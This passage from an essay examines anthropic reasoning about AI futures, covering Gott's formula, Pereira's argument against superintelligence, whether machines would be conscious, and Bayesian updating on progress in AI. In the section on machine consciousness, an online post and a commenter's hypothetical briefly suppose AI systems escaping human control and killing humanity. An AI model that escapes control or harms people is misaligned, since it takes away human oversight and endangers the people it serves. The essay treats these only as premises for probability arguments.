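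Counting researchers would also have performed poorly in the past. With a five-year doubling time, someone in 1976 would have given an even chance of success by 1981, and someone in 1996 an even chance by 2001. A defender can answer that if growth continues until the machines arrive, half of all research will happen in the last five years, so most people who ever make this forecast will make it near the end. That is true, but it is also true that about 90 per cent of the people who enter Leslie's Shooting Room get shot, even though each group faces only a one in 36 chance.

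### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Toby Pereira (2017) reasons from the kind of mind we have rather than from when we live. He starts by arguing that if many other species are conscious, humans are a tiny minority of conscious beings, and a conscious being chosen at random would almost certainly not be human.

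Pereira's solution is to give more weight to larger minds. Under his "Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption", you should reason as if your present moment of experience were a random sample from all such moments, each weighted by how much consciousness it contains. He compares this with the surface of the Earth, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. One human would then count for a great many mice. Pereira admits that humans might still not outweigh all the other animals, but he thinks a good measure of consciousness could settle the matter.

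The same rule would make a superintelligent machine count for far more than a human. Pereira has in mind a machine that surpasses the cleverest human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. His argument then runs:

- If we create one such machine, we or the machines will create many.
- If there are many, they will account for most of the conscious experience that ever exists.
- They probably don't account for most of it, since we would then be very unlikely to find ourselves human.
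- So we will probably not create one.

Pereira doesn't identify what would stop us from building superintelligence. We might destroy ourselves first, or it might be much harder to build than people expect. He also thinks the argument makes human-level machines less likely. Suppose you think there is a 40 per cent chance that we never build human-level machines, a 20 per cent chance that we build them but go no further, and a 40 per cent chance that we go on to build superintelligence. If you then rule out superintelligence, the chance of human-level machines falls from 60 per cent to 33 per cent.

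The premise that there would be many machines matters less than it seems to, because one enormous mind could account for most experience just as well. The machines might also simulate people like us. Pereira replies that a computer can't simulate its whole universe in real time, since the simulation would have to contain the computer, which would have to contain the simulation, and so on. He expects simulated minds to be too few, or their surroundings too sparse, to change the result. But Turchin suggests that human-like observers would be in the majority after all if each superintelligence ran many simulations of the past. Pereira's regress doesn't exclude this, because a simulation of the past needs only enough detail to convince the people in it.

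The weakest premise is that the machines would account for most conscious experience, because it requires them to be conscious. Pereira considers John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. Searle concludes that a digital computer, which also only follows rules, understands nothing. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, so the understanding may belong to the whole system. He adds that even if Searle is right about digital computers, people might build a conscious machine that works more like a brain.

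These replies show that conscious machines are possible, but the argument needs them to be likely. Suppose you give superintelligence a 50 per cent chance, and an even chance of being conscious if it exists. Suppose also that conscious superintelligence would make human experience one part in a thousand of the total. The three possibilities then have these weights:

50 × 1 = 50 for no superintelligence

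25 × 1 = 25 for unconscious superintelligence

25 × 1/1,000 = 0.025 for conscious superintelligence

The probability of superintelligence falls from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent, and nearly all of that 33 per cent is the probability of unconscious superintelligence. If you had started out 90 per cent sure that superintelligence would be unconscious, the probability of superintelligence would fall only to 47 per cent.

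The weighting rule is doubtful as well. Pereira adopts it largely because it makes humans typical, and then uses our typicality as evidence about the future. Turchin's reference class excludes mice without any weighting by size, because it leaves out beings unable to consider the argument. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption can use it to cancel Pereira's result, just as they can use it to cancel the doomsday argument.

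### Are we human because machines won't be conscious?

Someone who is confident that superintelligence is coming could use the same reasoning to conclude that it won't be conscious. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, an online post, makes this argument about a future in which machines escape human control and fill the universe. If those machines were conscious, nearly every observer would be a machine, and you should have expected to be one rather than a human. The post calls this "just a musing" and leans most towards the view that anthropic reasoning is a bad way to predict a civilisation's future from inside it.

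A commenter tested the idea with two equally likely universes. In each, 10^11 humans build machines that kill them. In one universe the machines are conscious and multiply until there are 10^50 of them, while in the other they are unconscious. By doomsday reasoning, a human is 10^39 times more likely to be in the universe with unconscious machines. But both universes have the same number of humans, so if both exist, half of the humans who reason this way are wrong. Under the self-indication assumption, a human considers the two universes equally likely.

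Another commenter replied that only one observer in 10^39 is wrong if you count the machines too. But the machines already know that conscious machines exist, so their being right doesn't help a human who is trying to find out.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep a form of self-sampling but consider our being human only weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings. In their main example, Alice was born in Wales, has spent her life in a cell, and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. She starts by considering every possible split between them equally likely. When she takes her own birth into account, her probability that Wales has more people rises from one half to three quarters, so she favors the wrong country, but not with unreasonable confidence.

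If you began with the same ignorance about humans and conscious machines, being human would likewise make it 75 per cent probable that humans are the majority. The example of two universes gave near certainty because it started from different priors. If every split is equally likely, there is only one chance in a million that humans make up less than a millionth of the total, so a vast majority of machines is improbable from the start. The commenter instead gave an even chance to a universe with 10^39 machines for every human. Under self-sampling, being human is overwhelming evidence against a human share of one in 10^39, but only weak evidence for a share of 60 per cent over one of 30.

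*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, another online post, offers a different reason not to be surprised at living early. People ask this sort of question mainly early in history, when they have begun to do science but don't yet have a better way to answer it. The point applies even better to machines, because anyone who wonders whether superintelligence will ever exist must live before it does, however many machines come afterwards.

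### The argument applied to itself

People have also used Gott's formula to predict how long they will go on discussing the doomsday argument. Turchin did so seriously, and Gwern's *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025) as a joke. Gwern counted 44 mentions of the argument on LessWrong, a discussion site, in the 16 years since it opened in 2009. The formula gives an even chance of at most 44 more mentions, which would take until 2041 at the same rate. The 95 per cent interval for the last mention runs from late 2025 to 2649.

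| What the author counted | Date of calculation | Median end |
|---|---|---|
| People who know the argument (Turchin) | 2018 | 2036 |
| Years since 1993 (Turchin) | 2018 | 2043 |
| Scholarly articles (Turchin) | 2018 | 2049 |
| Mentions on LessWrong since 2009 (Gwern) | 2025 | 2041 |
| Years since 1970 (a comment on the essay about longevity) | 2026 | 2082 |

Gwern's 2041 is close to Turchin's 2043 because Turchin added 25 years to 2018 and Gwern added 16 to 2025, though Gwern credited "divine benevolence" for the match. If Gwern had started in 1993, as Turchin did, the answer would have been 2057. Repeating Turchin's method today gives 2059.

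The comment that starts in 1970 defends this date as the time when people began to think about anthropic reasoning. It treats its result as support for the doomsday argument because counting all human births gives a roughly similar result. But counting births gives about an 8 per cent chance of an end by 2100, while counting years since 1970 gives 57 per cent. The two figures also describe different events, since people could lose interest in anthropic reasoning without dying out. Turchin looked for signs of lost interest and found that Google searches for the doomsday argument had fallen by more than half between 2008 and 2017, although scholars were still publishing on it at a steady rate.

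A machine could make the same calculation about itself. *How will an AGI/ASI treat its position in the sequence of observers* points out that if the number of AI systems keeps growing exponentially, a system that considers its place in the sequence will find itself exceptionally early. Its conclusion would depend on whether it counted only AIs. Suppose there have been a million AI observers so far. A system that counted only those would be 95 per cent confident that there will never be more than 20 million. If it also counted the 117 billion humans, the limit would be about 2.3 trillion observers, nearly all of whom could be AIs.

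### Evidence that the formula leaves out

Gott's formula uses only the age of AI research, so it would give the same median of 2096 even if no program had ever learned to play draughts. Caves thinks you can usually learn more about something's future from watching how it develops than from its age. AI research is a good example, because people can measure what the systems do each year.

Brewer and colleagues make a similar point with an extreme case. Suppose a disaster leaves Alice as the last human alive. Being last is evidence that few people lived before her, but it hardly affects her estimate because she already knows a great deal about how many there were. We know much less about the future than she knows about the past, but what we know about AI can still easily outweigh the evidence from the field's age.

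Suppose someone starts with the formula's 12.5 per cent for human-level machines by 2036, which is odds of one to seven. She then decides that current systems' performance in writing software and doing mathematics is ten times as probable if the machines will arrive by then as if they won't. The odds become ten to seven, or about 59 per cent. If she thinks it only twice as probable, she gets 22 per cent. Most of her disagreement with other forecasters will be about whether to multiply by ten, two or some other factor, which she can't work out from her own place in history.

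She also has to be careful about counting researchers. Many people joined the field because the systems had started to work, so the field's growth already reflects some of that progress. If she starts from the median of 2031 and then moves it earlier because the systems are impressive, she counts some of the evidence twice.
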